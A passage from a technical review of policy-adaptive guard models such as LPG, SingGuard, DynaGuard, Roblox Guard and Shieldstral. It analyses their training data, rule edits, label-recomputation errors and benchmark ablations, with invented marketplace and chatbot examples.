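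Li and colleagues describe deleting rules only for testing. They altered the DynaBench test by shuffling the rules in half of the examples. In 30% of the examples labelled as violations, they also removed every violated rule and changed the label to "safe". Their detailed account of the training data includes no deletions and specifies that the violated rules always stay in the list, although they call the altered test "in-distribution" for LPG, which might suggest that the training data includes deletions too.

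The training lists therefore vary a great deal while the verdicts stay the same. A harmful text from one of the general safety datasets is a violation whatever other rules surround it, so a policy-blind classifier could learn that verdict from the text alone. But LPG must also name the violated rule, as in "unsafe, policy 3", and the rule's number changes with each list. This forces the model to match content to clauses, but it could still classify a text as harmful first and then pick the nearest rule. In nearly half of its training data, every harmful text violates a listed rule.

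The results on DynaBench are as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, altered test | F1, original test | F1, altered test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.9 | 63.1 | 23.0 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 67.4 | 65.0 | 53.3 | 55.1 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 71.8 | 59.5 | 69.9 | 53.2 |
| LPG-4B | 73.9 | 72.2 | 61.3 | 58.8 |

When Li and colleagues altered the test, DynaGuard-4B lost 12 points of accuracy and LPG lost fewer than 2. They conclude that LPG depends less on surface features such as the order of the rules. That may be right, but the altered test also has more allowed content, which favours models that tend to answer "allowed". Qwen3-4B gained 6 points on it without any training. LPG may have the same advantage, because on the original test it made fewer errors than DynaGuard-4B but had a lower F1, which implies that it caught about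 a third fewer violations.

The share of LPG's verdicts that change after a deletion would settle the question, but Li and colleagues published that share only for three other models.

LPG's main purpose is speed. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote out its reasoning about what the user wanted and which rules applied. LPG learned to compress this reasoning into ten steps, in which it feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of writing words. It then writes only the verdict. An answer takes 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. A version trained on the same data without the ten steps scored 68.1% on the altered test, so fine-tuning on this data added about 5 points over the untuned model, and the hidden reasoning added about 4 more. No ablation was run to measure the effect of the sampled lists separately.

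LPG's best result is 96.9% accuracy on GuardSet-X, but 7,491 of its training examples came from that dataset. On PolicyGuardBench, a web-agent test held out of training, LPG's F1 was 77.9, barely above DynaGuard-4B's 77.0 and well below GPT-4o's 87.8.

### SingGuard's edits and invented rules

Ant Group's SingGuard, from June 2026, is a family of guard models for text and images that uses the full range of policy changes. An operator can replace the default policy with another. Its model card gives an example policy with two rules, one on sexual content and one on real-world crimes, including weapons. The question "Where can I buy a gun?" violates that policy but would be allowed without the second rule.

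In training, the team showed the model several views of a policy:

- the full default taxonomy, with more than 80 specific risks
- a subset of it
- a single rule, which might or might not be relevant to the content
- a merged or reworded version of several rules

They also varied the layout and the level of detail. Some policies had complete rules, some had summaries and some had only titles. Using only titles is questionable, because a policy as vague as the single word "harassment" lets the classifier use the shortcut again.

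*SingGuard* then edits the rules by widening or narrowing their scope, adding exemptions, and changing what evidence or intent a violation requires and which rule takes priority. It recomputes the label after each edit.

Here is an invented policy for a second-hand marketplace:

> 1. Prohibited: offers to sell a knife with a blade longer than 10 cm.
> 2. Allowed: kitchen equipment.
> 3. If clauses 1 and 2 conflict, clause 1 applies.

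Someone posts: "Chef's knife for sale, 20 cm blade, hardly used. £15, cash only." Clauses 1 and 2 both cover the post, and clause 3 gives priority to the prohibition, so it is a violation. Each row below makes one change to the original policy:

| Edit | New wording | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrower scope | Clause 1: "offers to sell a folding knife with a blade longer than 10 cm" | Allowed | A chef's knife does not fold. |
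| Intent requirement | Clause 1 adds: "if the seller presents it as a weapon" | Allowed | The seller presents it as a kitchen tool. |
| Exemption | Clause 1 adds: "except antiques" | Violation | Nothing suggests that the knife is an antique. |
| Evidence requirement | Clause 1 adds: "if the post states the length of the blade" | Violation | The post gives the length as 20 cm. |
| Priority | Clause 3: "If clauses 1 and 2 conflict, clause 2 applies" | Allowed | Clause 2 allows kitchen equipment. |
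| New rule | Clause 1: "Prohibited: posts that accept only cash" | Violation | The post says "cash only". |

A classifier that ignores the policy gets three of the six right, and so does one that allows the post whenever an edit adds a condition and otherwise keeps the original label. The second classifier wrongly allows the post under the exemption and the evidence requirement, and wrongly keeps the original label after the change of priority. Edits that leave the label unchanged are therefore as necessary as edits that flip it.

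The post shows two of the four transitions in SingGuard's training data, from violation to allowed and from violation to violation. A second post, "Free to collect: my old machete", shows the other two. It is allowed at first because clause 1 covers only sales. If the marketplace extends the clause to knives that people give away, the post becomes a violation. If the marketplace instead adds an exemption for antiques, the post remains allowed.

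The priority edit is hard to reconcile with one of SingGuard's own features. To check long policies quickly, the model can judge the content against each rule separately and in parallel. This made the smallest SingGuard model more than five times faster on a policy of 30 rules, and the team found that separate checks are also more reliable than a joint one. But a model that judges clause 1 without seeing clauses 2 and 3 cannot account for clause 2 now taking priority, so the method suits policies whose rules are independent.

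For rules outside the taxonomy, a language model uses the content to generate a new rule and the label that should follow from it. The new rules cover subjects such as behaviour at sports events or advice on health and finance. Other models then check that each rule is fluent, does not duplicate an existing one, is general enough and applies to the content. All examples with changed policies go through a final check. The label must agree with the edited policy, the answer must name a rule in that policy, and if the label is "violation", an active rule must match the content. The team discards examples that fail or sends the rule back for revision.

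The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning on about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 with images. More than a million of them included written reasoning that goes through the policy rule by rule. The team does not say how many examples had edited or invented rules.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, with examples weighted towards new rules, irrelevant rules, changed labels and cases close to an exemption. The algorithm, DAPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers. Each answer earns

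R = 0.8 × (correct verdict) + 0.2 × (correct rule)

where each bracket is 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The average is 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.46, so the scores become +1.2, +0.8, −1.0 and −1.0. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every score is zero and the example has no effect. That is a good reason to select examples with changed policies, because the model is more likely to give mixed answers to them.

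SingGuard gives a one-word verdict, reasons, then gives a final answer. The team worried that the reasoning would merely defend the first verdict, so they excluded that word from the reinforcement learning update. A response that begins with "safe" and corrects itself to "unsafe" can still earn the full reward.

### SingGuard's dynamic-rule test

The team's 2,000-example test, which revealed Qwen3-VL-8B's bias towards "allowed", has 500 examples for each of the four transitions. In every example, the team removed any default rule that the content violates and included one or two irrelevant default rules and one or two irrelevant new ones. In half of the examples, they also added a new rule that prohibits the content. The test therefore covers only the removal and addition of whole rules, although the training data includes narrowed scopes, exemptions and changed priorities.

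SingGuard averaged 74.2% in slow mode, where it writes out its reasoning, against 64.7% for the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 57.0% on content that is normally harmless but newly prohibited, and fell from 73.8% to 72.2% on content that is normally harmful but newly allowed. The fall is 8 examples out of 500 and could be chance, but accuracy clearly did not improve as it did on newly prohibited content, where SingGuard got 95 more examples right.

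The pattern is easier to interpret if we convert the accuracies into the share of content that each model flagged (the team counts malformed answers as errors, so a few of these "flags" may be malformed answers):

| Content | Does a rule prohibit it? | Qwen3-VL-8B flagged | SingGuard flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normally harmful | Yes | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Normally harmful | No | 26.2% | 27.8% |
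| Normally harmless | Yes | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Normally harmless | No | 5.6% | 8.4% |

A classifier that ignored the policy would flag the same share of harmful content whether or not a rule prohibited it. A matching rule raised that share by 26 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 48 points for SingGuard. On harmless content, the effect of a matching rule was 32 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 49 points for SingGuard. So SingGuard uses the policy more, and its improvement doesn't come only from flagging more content overall.

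The default label still influences SingGuard's decisions. When no rule prohibited the content, SingGuard flagged normally harmful content 19 points more often than normally harmless content, compared with 21 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. When a rule did prohibit it, the gap was 19 points, compared with 14 for Qwen3-VL-8B. SingGuard is better than Qwen3-VL-8B at noticing rules that apply, but on this test it is no better at letting harmful content through when no rule applies. The team concludes that a guard model must learn when a risk falls outside the active policy.

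The edited policies may have prevented a larger increase. SingGuard also trained on a huge amount of ordinary safety data, and its average F1 on standard image tests is 0.91, compared with 0.72 for Qwen3-VL-8B. We might expect a model that catches so much more harmful content to flag much more of it under permissive policies too, but the increase was only from 26.2% to 27.8%. To test this explanation, the team would have to train the same model on the same data without the edited policies, and they report no such ablation.

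Their ablation compares the stages of training instead. Accuracy on the changed policies was 70.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.2% after reinforcement learning in slow mode. The second stage changed both the algorithm and the selection of examples, so the edited policies alone may not explain the 3-point gain. Reasoning also helps without special training. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model that reasons before it answers, scored 70.9% on the same test and slightly outperformed SingGuard on newly allowed content, with 73.6%.

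SingGuard also had an advantage because its training and test data were made in the same way. For both, language models examined the content, proposed new rules and checked one another's output, and both sets use the same four transitions. Even if no rule appears in both, SingGuard was trained on many rules written this way, while Qwen was trained on none. Rules written by human moderators would make a fairer comparison. The team does not report a human check of the 2,000 labels, so some of the remaining errors may be in the labels themselves.

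### How recomputed labels go wrong

Errors in recomputed labels do more damage than ordinary labelling errors because they tend to occur in the examples meant to teach the model to read the policy. If an edit should change a label but the recomputed label stays the same, training rewards the model for ignoring the edit.

The simplest error is to delete one violated clause and overlook another. Suppose the marketplace also prohibits "dangerous items of any kind". An offer to sell a machete then violates two clauses. If a program deletes only the clause on knives and changes the label to "allowed", the label is wrong because the program had identified only part of V(x, P).

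Llama Guard's taxonomy is prone to this error. Its criminal planning category covers only content that fits no other category, so an arson plan that counts as violence falls under violence and hate. If the program deletes the violence and hate category, the plan falls under criminal planning instead. The correct label is still "unsafe", but the rule that Inan and colleagues describe would change it to "safe". They do not say whether they made an exception. Violence and hate accounted for about a quarter of the harmful prompts, though only some of those would also count as planning a crime.

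Category hierarchies cause the same problem. *Shieldstral* (2026) organises its training categories as a tree, in which content that violates a narrow category also violates every broader category above it. It creates additional correct examples by pairing the same content with each broader category and labelling each pair a violation. A program that deleted only the narrow category would have to leave the label unchanged, because the content would still violate the broader ones.

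Adding rules carries the opposite risk, that a text labelled "safe" violates one of the new rules. Li and colleagues mix in rules from another dataset but do not describe checking whether the text violates them. A friendly message full of swearing may be harmless under its own dataset's rules and violate an imported rule against profanity, but it would keep the label "safe".

Their published training data, *latent policy guard 40k*, also shows how an old label can be wrong after a team rewrites the rule. One record contains the request "Tell me a hot and sexy story" and two rules, one against toxic, abusive or hateful content and one against attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. The record marks the request as a violation of the first rule, which does not mention sex. The original dataset probably defined toxicity more broadly, and the team kept its label after narrowing the definition.

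The written reasoning in the data hides such errors because Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the label in advance, so that its reasoning would always support it. When the label is wrong, the model still has to justify it. In one record, a rule requires answers in LaTeX, and the summary reads "Policy 0 is cited as violated, though the LaTeX formatting is correct". In another, the reasoning cites rule 2, again about LaTeX, as violated but quotes rule 1, a ban on advice about growing psychedelic mushrooms. The conversation is about nutrients for growing herbs. These two records are little evidence of how common the problem is, but a model that had not seen the label might have disagreed with it and exposed the error.

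A labelling model can also ignore the edit. The language models that Alloula and colleagues tested changed too few verdicts when the definition changed, so a team that uses such models to recompute labels will leave some labels unchanged that should have flipped. *Jev-Guard* (2026) gives an example from a model that checks AI agents' actions against written rules. The developers lowered the limit for keeping data from 90 days to 30, which should have changed six actions from compliant to violation. One of the model's two outputs still classed all six as compliant. The other followed the edit but also flagged six actions that kept data for only 14 days, which both limits allow. The developers could detect these errors because they had set the correct answers with fixed formulas, much as Song and colleagues compute labels from executable rules.

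Asking several models and keeping only the labels on which they agree may not help. Suppose 1,000 edits should each flip a label, and two labelling models each miss 300 of the changes. If they miss them independently, both will keep the old label 90 times and both will change it 490 times. The team discards the other 420 examples, and about 16% of the remaining labels are wrong. If both models miss the same 300, the team discards nothing and 30% of the labels are wrong. Models that share a conventional idea of harm will probably be closer to the second case. Even in the first case, the filter removes 42% of the label flips, which are the examples most needed for training.

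SingGuard's team reports that its group of annotating models was more than 90% accurate on a human-labelled set. That figure is for its standard safety labels, not the labels under edited policies, which probably contain more errors.

Invented rules can be too narrow, because the easiest way for a language model to write a rule that prohibits a single photo is to describe the photo. SingGuard's developers ask for general rules and have other models check for this, but a sample of the model's reasoning suggests that some narrow ones got through. The image in the sample shows a rhinoceros near water, and one of the rules in the policy is titled "Wildlife in Aquatic or Semi-Aquatic Environments". A model could easily have written this rule to fit the photo, and it is hard to imagine a platform that needs it.

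In the rhinoceros example, SingGuard classifies the scene as matching the rule but allows the photo on the grounds that a neutral wildlife photo is not unsafe. The sample gives only the rule's title, so the full rule may have supported that verdict. But if the rule prohibited such photos, the model applied its default idea of harm instead of the rule.

Rules of this kind allow a new shortcut. If the matching rule always describes the content and the irrelevant rules are always about something else, the model can predict the label by comparing subjects. It would flag the rhinoceros whenever a rule mentioned wildlife and water, without learning to apply exemptions or conditions.

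*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, offers a partial remedy for both invented answers and narrow rules. It explains that a language model which writes a rule and an answer together may make up the answer to justify a bad rule. The same model therefore answers again, given the text and the new rule but not its first answer. A judge model then checks the result, and the example is discarded if the judge disagrees. This catches an answer that does not follow from the rule, but not a bias that the two models share.

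They also ask for rules that come close to prohibiting a text but don't, by widening a category of risk while still leaving the text outside it. For the rhinoceros, such a rule might prohibit photos of people feeding wild animals at a watering hole. A model that only compares subjects would flag the photo. Labeling it correctly requires applying the whole rule, since nobody in the photo is feeding anything.

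## Generating new rules and questions in bulk

Editing a policy tends to produce policies that resemble it. CoPE's variants cover only seven subjects, and some of SingGuard's invented rules describe little more than the image that prompted them. Three other teams have tried to get more variety by producing rules, instructions or questions in bulk. They report 40,000 policies, 384,000 instructions and 54.1 million samples, but these totals aren't directly comparable because each team counted something different.

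### DynaGuard's bank of rules

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on rules that mostly have nothing to do with harm. They had company chatbots in mind, which can make mistakes that ordinary harm taxonomies don't cover. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, wrongly offered customers refunds, and the airline was held legally responsible for them.

The team built its dataset, DynaBench, in six steps:

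1. People wrote about 500 detailed rules. To spread the subjects out, the team gave them 25 themes, from discounts and tone to medical privacy law and video-game characters, plus a list of 204 industries.
2. In interactive sessions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded these into 5,000 rules. Reviewers removed ambiguous and badly formed ones.
3. A program combined rules into policies by theme, mixing rules for one industry with rules that suit any company. The median policy has four rules and the longest has 103.
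4. A language model paraphrased the rules in each policy, for a total of 40,000 different policies.
5. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini wrote dialogues between a customer and a chatbot for each policy, using invented profiles of both. The instructions said whether the chatbot should obey or break the rules, and whether the customer should try to trick it.
6. GPT-4o judged each dialogue against one rule at a time. If the chatbot broke any rule, the label was "violation".

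The 40,000 policies average 6.4 rules each, or about 256,000 in total, so each of the 5,000 rules appears about 50 times. The model sees each rule in different words and alongside different rules, which should stop it from memorising whole policies. But the range of things a policy can prohibit is still limited by the 5,000 rules and the 500 they came from.

Labelling one rule at a time is easier than the guard model's task of checking the whole list at once. But small errors add up, so if GPT-4o wrongly reported a violation for 1% of rules, it would mislabel nearly 10% of the dialogues that comply with a ten-rule policy. The team tested its pipeline on 40 examples at a time and revised it until people agreed with at least 90% of the labels, which took four rounds. Three annotators then checked 743 finished examples, chosen to be harder than average, and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

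The 543 test examples had more human input. People decided how each dialogue should go, and language models helped to write it. None of the rules appear in training. In one example, a gym's chatbot must not reveal members' appointment times. A customer asks for slots before noon if a certain member has a session on 14 August, and after noon otherwise. The chatbot offers slots, which reveals whether the member has a session that day. In another example, the chatbot must not bring up shell companies, and it recommends a firm in the Cayman Islands that sells seashells. The correct answer is "allowed", but a model that only compared the subject of the rule with that of the dialogue would probably get it wrong.

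DynaBench has a great variety of rules but probably few label flips. Each dialogue is written to fit a policy, and Hoover and colleagues do not describe reusing one under a second policy that would change its label. This may explain why DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in only 36% of cases when Li and colleagues deleted the violated rule. In its training data, a chatbot that gives in to a pushy customer has nearly always broken a rule, so the model can learn to flag chatbots that give in without finding the rule they broke. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning eroded the model's ability to reason about policies, but they compared DynaGuard-8B with the smaller Qwen3-4B, not with Qwen3-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from.

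### What the business rules taught

The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 40,000 DynaBench examples and 40,000 from four public safety datasets. A third of the examples included written reasoning. A round of reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples followed, using GRPO, the algorithm on which SingGuard's DAPO builds. These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Model | DynaBench | Average of six safety tests |
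| --- | --- | --- |
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 22.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3 do well on familiar harms and very badly on business rules, as one would expect from models with fixed taxonomies. The ablations on Qwen3-4B are more informative because they change only the training data. Each trained model in this table also had the reinforcement learning:

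| Fine-tuning data | WildGuard (safety) | DynaBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| 40,000 safety examples | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| 40,000 DynaBench examples | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| 20,000 of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| 40,000 of each | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Training on DynaBench alone raised the safety score by 27 points, although that data contains no safety taxonomy. This is some of the better evidence that practice with one kind of rule helps with another. Part of the gain may simply come from correcting Qwen3-4B's tendency to answer "allowed", which keeps its F1 low before tuning. But the safety examples must have corrected that tendency on WildGuard too, and they added less than 7 points on DynaBench. So transfer from business rules to safety was much stronger than the reverse.

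Reasoning seems to matter for this transfer. When the team trained Qwen3-4B on 40,000 DynaBench labels without reasoning or reinforcement learning, it scored 75.9 on DynaBench, as good as the full method, but only 53.2 on WildGuard.

The safety half of the training mixture uses policies that restate common harms, such as "Do not print harmful content", which a model can apply without reading them. Adding 40,000 of these examples to the 40,000 from DynaBench lowered the DynaBench score from 75.4 to 71.8. The team saw the same trade-off in reinforcement learning, where training beyond 11,000 examples improved DynaBench results but worsened safety results.

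Results are weaker outside DynaBench. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested DynaGuard-8B on records of AI agents using software tools under user-defined policies. Its F1 was 77.3 on DynaBench and 67.0 on these records. The reported precision and recall suggest that half of the records are violations, so a program that flagged everything would also have scored 67. DynaGuard's accuracy of 64% is better than chance. The drop in F1 is large, although the records differ from customer-service dialogues in more than their rules.

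### Formatting instructions as unseen rules

Hoover and colleagues also tested DynaGuard on IFEval, a public benchmark of instructions that were not written for guard models. A program can check each instruction, such as a word limit or a required format. Ministral-8B, a small general-purpose model, answered the benchmark's 541 prompts and broke the instructions in 232 of them. DynaGuard-8B then judged each answer, using the prompt's instructions as its policy. It caught 157 of the 232 failures and wrongly flagged 43 of the 309 compliant answers, for an F1 of 0.73.

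The team then passed DynaGuard's explanations back to Ministral and let it try again. Ministral corrected 32 answers, which raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other guard models gave no improvement.

The wording of these instructions was new to DynaGuard, but the model had very likely trained on formatting rules. Style was one of the 25 themes for the rule writers, and the prompt that GPT-4o used to label the training data includes, as a worked example, a rule requiring JSON output.

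A second limitation is that no model has learned to treat bulleted lists as harmful, so the written rule doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned. IFEval's instructions resemble the ban on ball sports that most models applied easily in the tests by Alloula and colleagues. *SafePyramid* makes a related criticism of DynaBench, where rules such as "Never use emojis" resemble ordinary instructions more than safety policies. DynaBench does include some policies that allow normally restricted content, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. IFEval has no such policies, so DynaGuard's score on it is evidence that the model reads rules, but not that it would follow them when they conflict with its defaults.

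### Roblox Guard and its four taxonomies

The gaming platform Roblox released a guard model in 2025 that it trained on 384,233 examples. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, describe these as diverse policy instructions over varying taxonomies. The examples come from three public datasets (Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails) and a synthetic set based on Roblox's own rules. The team kept each dataset's categories and definitions instead of translating them into one scheme, so the model has to work with several ways of categorizing harm.

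There are still only four taxonomies, with at most 73 categories between them, and many of these overlap. The variety lies mostly in the content. To produce the 173,831 synthetic examples, the team used a three-stage pipeline:

1. A small DeepSeek model received the text of Roblox's policy and wrote requests designed to make a chatbot break it.
2. Three other language models answered the requests.
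3. Two larger models judged each exchange against Roblox's Community Standards.

The pipeline generates new tests of one policy, but no new policies. This trains the model thoroughly on Roblox's rules without training it to handle changes to them.

The team uses the name "input inversion" for varying the form of the task. Its paper describes this in three ways, all of which keep the rules the same. A diagram shows the parts of the answer (reasoning, label and category) in different orders. The text describes combining instructions for judging a user's prompt with instructions for judging the chatbot's reply. The ablation replaces the variation with a single fixed instruction template.

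The team trained three more models, each without one ingredient, and compared F1 scores on 13 tests:

| Test | Full model | No synthetic data | No written reasoning | One fixed template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobloxGuard-Eval | 79.6 | 20.3 | 82.3 | 80.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.3 | 49.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 77.1 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| WildGuard, replies | 80.6 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 78.0 |
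| Average of all 13 | 84.2 | – | 83.1 | 83.4 |

Template variety raised scores by 0.8 points on average, and written reasoning raised them by 1.1, but both slightly lowered the score on Roblox's own test. None of the 13 tests changes the policy while keeping the content the same, so varied templates might still improve policy-following in a way these scores don't measure.

Removing the synthetic data lowered the model's score on RobloxGuard-Eval by 59 points, which the team presents as proof of the data's value. But RobloxGuard-Eval tests the same taxonomy that the synthetic data came from. Without that data, the model was trained on three other taxonomies, with varied templates and reasoning, and scored 20.3 when given Roblox's taxonomy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored 66.3 on the same test and ShieldGemma scored 55.5, both without any training on Roblox's rules. Training on three taxonomies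 evidently did not teach the model to apply a new one. Part of the failure could be technical, since the same model produced no valid answers on another test, HarmBench.

Nandwana and colleagues say the full model does well on RobloxGuard-Eval without task-specific tuning, but this is hard to accept because 45% of the model's training data was written to test Roblox's policy. The test also gives little evidence of how well the model applies Roblox's more unusual rules. Of its 892 violations, only five concern soliciting donations and two concern paid random items, compared with 124 for illegal or regulated goods.

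### Shieldstral's paired questions

Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model from the French AI company Mistral (summer 2026), uses a yes-or-no question instead of a policy, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model receives the question along with a general instruction and a text or image. As with ShieldGemma, the software compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and it flags content that scores above 0.5.

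This format let the team merge datasets with incompatible labels, because every label can become the answer to some question. According to *Shieldstral*, 45.2 million of the 54.1 million samples came from public text datasets and 4.5 million involve images. A program turns a text labelled as violent into one example asking about violence (answer "yes") and others asking about harms the text does not contain (answer "no"). The correct answer for a harmful text is therefore often "no", which never happens in a dataset that only asks whether content is harmful.

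The general instruction also sets a level of strictness, which the team chose separately for each dataset. Jailbreak data comes with strict instructions, and data on response quality comes with lenient ones. The team does not describe giving the same text different labels under strict and lenient instructions, so the model could rely on the type of text instead of the stated strictness, and changing the setting may have little effect.

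The remaining 4.4 million samples are synthetic. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that a model trained on a fixed set of policies learns only those policies, so the company used sets of similar policies that are easy to confuse. Mistral started with a tree of 73 narrow categories in 11 broad classes, drawn from 11 existing taxonomies. A language model receives a harmless text, a target category and a sibling from the same part of the tree. It rewrites the text to violate the target but not the sibling, and writes a question about each category.

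For an invented example, take the harmless text "Where can I get a second-hand tent near Leeds?" The target category is illegal guns, and the sibling is weapons of mass destruction. The language model might turn the text into "Where can I get a second-hand pistol near Leeds without a licence?" The training examples would then be:

| Question about the rewritten text | Answer | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
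| Is the writer trying to obtain a gun illegally? | Yes | Target category |
| Does the writer want a weapon that could kill large numbers of people at once? | No | Sibling category |
| Does this text involve illegal weapons of any kind? | Yes | Broader category above the target |

The first two examples form a matched pair, so a classifier that ignores the policy must get one of them wrong. A classifier that only detects that the text is about weapons also fails, because both questions are about weapons.

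The pair does not teach a classifier to enforce bans on harmless things. All 73 categories are recognised kinds of harm or misuse, so the synthetic texts become violations by becoming harmful. Some of the public data covers other matters, such as whether a chatbot refused a request, but nothing in this recipe resembles a marketplace's ban on cash-only posts.

### Is the test taxonomy new?

To test whether Shieldstral can adapt, Mistral's team designed a second taxonomy with 52 narrow categories in 12 broad classes. The team wrote 90 fixed questions, one for each category at every level, and used different language models to generate the test texts. Each test pair combines one question with two texts, one about the target category and one about its sibling, which is the reverse of how the training pairs work. Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a much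 larger model that writes out its reasoning first.

The team argues that this cannot be memorisation, since no narrow category exactly matches one in training. The names and boundaries do differ. For instance, the training taxonomy divides sexual content by explicitness, while the test taxonomy divides it by consent. But the two taxonomies cover mostly the same subjects. One of the paper's own training examples asks whether a text encourages "acts of physical violence", and the test asks whether a message contains "physical violence or assault". The team found counterparts in the training taxonomy for 10 of the 12 broad classes, and placed drug crimes under the training class for criminal activity. Animal cruelty, election misinformation and defamation may be unusual categories for a guard model, but most people still consider them harmful.

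ShieldGemma's results show that a general grasp of a subject can be enough to answer broad questions about it. Although its training covered only six kinds of harm, the 9-billion-parameter version beat Shieldstral on the broad questions about privacy (96.7 to 93.3) and health (91.6 to 85.1). Shieldstral was far better where siblings are hard to tell apart, as with erotic content and pornography. On the question about erotic content, it scored 94.2 and ShieldGemma scored 39.2. The synthetic pairs were meant to teach this kind of distinction, so the result is some evidence that they worked.

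The ablations give a more complicated picture. The team ran them on a validation set whose texts came from the same language models as the training data. The untrained base model never flagged anything and was right 37.8% of the time, so 62.2% of the examples must be violations. From this and the reported precision and recall, we can estimate how often each version wrongly flagged a text about the sibling category:

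| Model | Violations caught | Sibling texts flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public data only | 46% | about 9% | 63% | 61% |
| Public and synthetic data | 95% | about 50% | 78% | 84% |
| Merged model | 86% | about 13% | 86% | 89% |
| A program that flags everything | 100% | 100% | 62% | 77% |

The synthetic data raised F1 by 23 points, which the team cites as evidence of real adaptation. However, the model trained on it also flagged half of the sibling texts, the mistake that the paired questions were supposed to prevent. It had become much more likely to answer "yes", which raises F1 when most of the examples are violations. Accuracy improved by 15 points, so the model learned something useful, but comparing the two versions at several thresholds would show how much of the gain came from better discrimination.

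The team solved most of the problem by merging the weights of three models, with 60% from the one trained on everything, 30% from the one trained on public data and 10% from Mistral's ordinary instruction-following model. Averaging a cautious model with an over-eager one produced a better model than either. No ablation separates the effect of the paired questions from that of 4.4 million extra texts. The team could have tested this by training on the same texts with only the "yes" questions.

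### How much variety is there?

The three datasets vary different parts of the task:

| | DynaGuard | Roblox Guard 1.0 | Shieldstral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule content | 5,000 rules, mostly about business | At most 73 categories of harm or misuse | 73 categories in the synthetic data, plus those of the public datasets |
| Taxonomy | None for its own rules | Four, unchanged | Many public ones, plus one tree |
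| Wording | A model paraphrases the rules | Instruction templates vary | Both instructions and questions vary |
| Length of policy | 1 to 103 rules | A list of categories | Usually one question |
| Same content with opposite labels | Not described | Not described | Yes |

DynaGuard has the widest range of rules, and Shieldstral has the most label flips. No team has combined the two on this scale. A program could do so by taking a DynaBench dialogue, attaching rules from other policies and having GPT-4o label the dialogue against each rule.

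None of the teams measured how different its rules are from one another. Hoover and colleagues come closest. They list five types that their 5,000 rules fall into, and they tested whether more training data kept helping. The number of rules is a poor guide to their variety, because a language model asked for ten more rules tends to return ten versions of the same obvious rule. *BARRED* (2026), which describes another method of generating training data for guard models, points to a partial remedy called Verbalized Sampling, in which the model lists several possible answers with their probabilities instead of giving one.

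A simple correction is to group rules that mean the same thing and compute the effective number of groups,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of rules in group i. Suppose that out of 100 rules, 50 are versions of "be polite", 30 are versions of "do not offer discounts" and the other 20 are all different. There are 22 groups, but N is only 5.1, because most of the training examples would repeat the same two ideas.

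The difficulty is deciding which rules mean the same thing. Similar wording is unreliable, as three invented rules for a shop's chatbot show:

| Rule | Offers 10% off to a student | Offers 10% off to a pensioner | Charges full price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Do not offer discounts. | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
| B. Never propose a lower price. | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
| C. Do not offer discounts, except to students. | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |

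A and C share most of their words but disagree about the student. A and B have hardly a word in common and never disagree. For training a classifier to read its policy, the useful distance between two rules is therefore the share of texts that they label differently:

d(P, Q) = share of texts x for which f(x, P) ≠ f(x, Q)

Here d(A, B) is 0 and d(A, C) is one third. The texts must include borderline cases, because nearly all rules would give the same "no violation" label to a random sample of customer chats.

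The same calculation identifies rules that restate common harms. If Q is the model's initial general notion of harm, the model learns nothing about reading policies from a rule with d(P, Q) near zero. "Do not print harmful content" would score close to zero, while a ban on mentioning competitors would score much higher on chats where competitors come up. By this measure, 500 unusual rules could be more useful for training than 50,000 ways of asking about violence.

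### From one question to a long policy

A Shieldstral question is far simpler than most real policies. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the model's documentation, advises users to put one policy in each query and run several queries if they have several policies. For a policy with exceptions, the operator also has to write the logic that combines the answers. The toxicity policy from the CoPE example, which prohibits threats and insulting names but allows mild names, would need three questions:

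- T: Does the message threaten another participant?
- N: Does it call another participant an insulting name?
- M: Are "clown", "goof" and "muppet" the only insulting names in it?

The message is a violation if T is yes, or if N is yes and M is no. The third question is very unlike the ones Shieldstral trained on because it is about a list of words rather than a category of harm.

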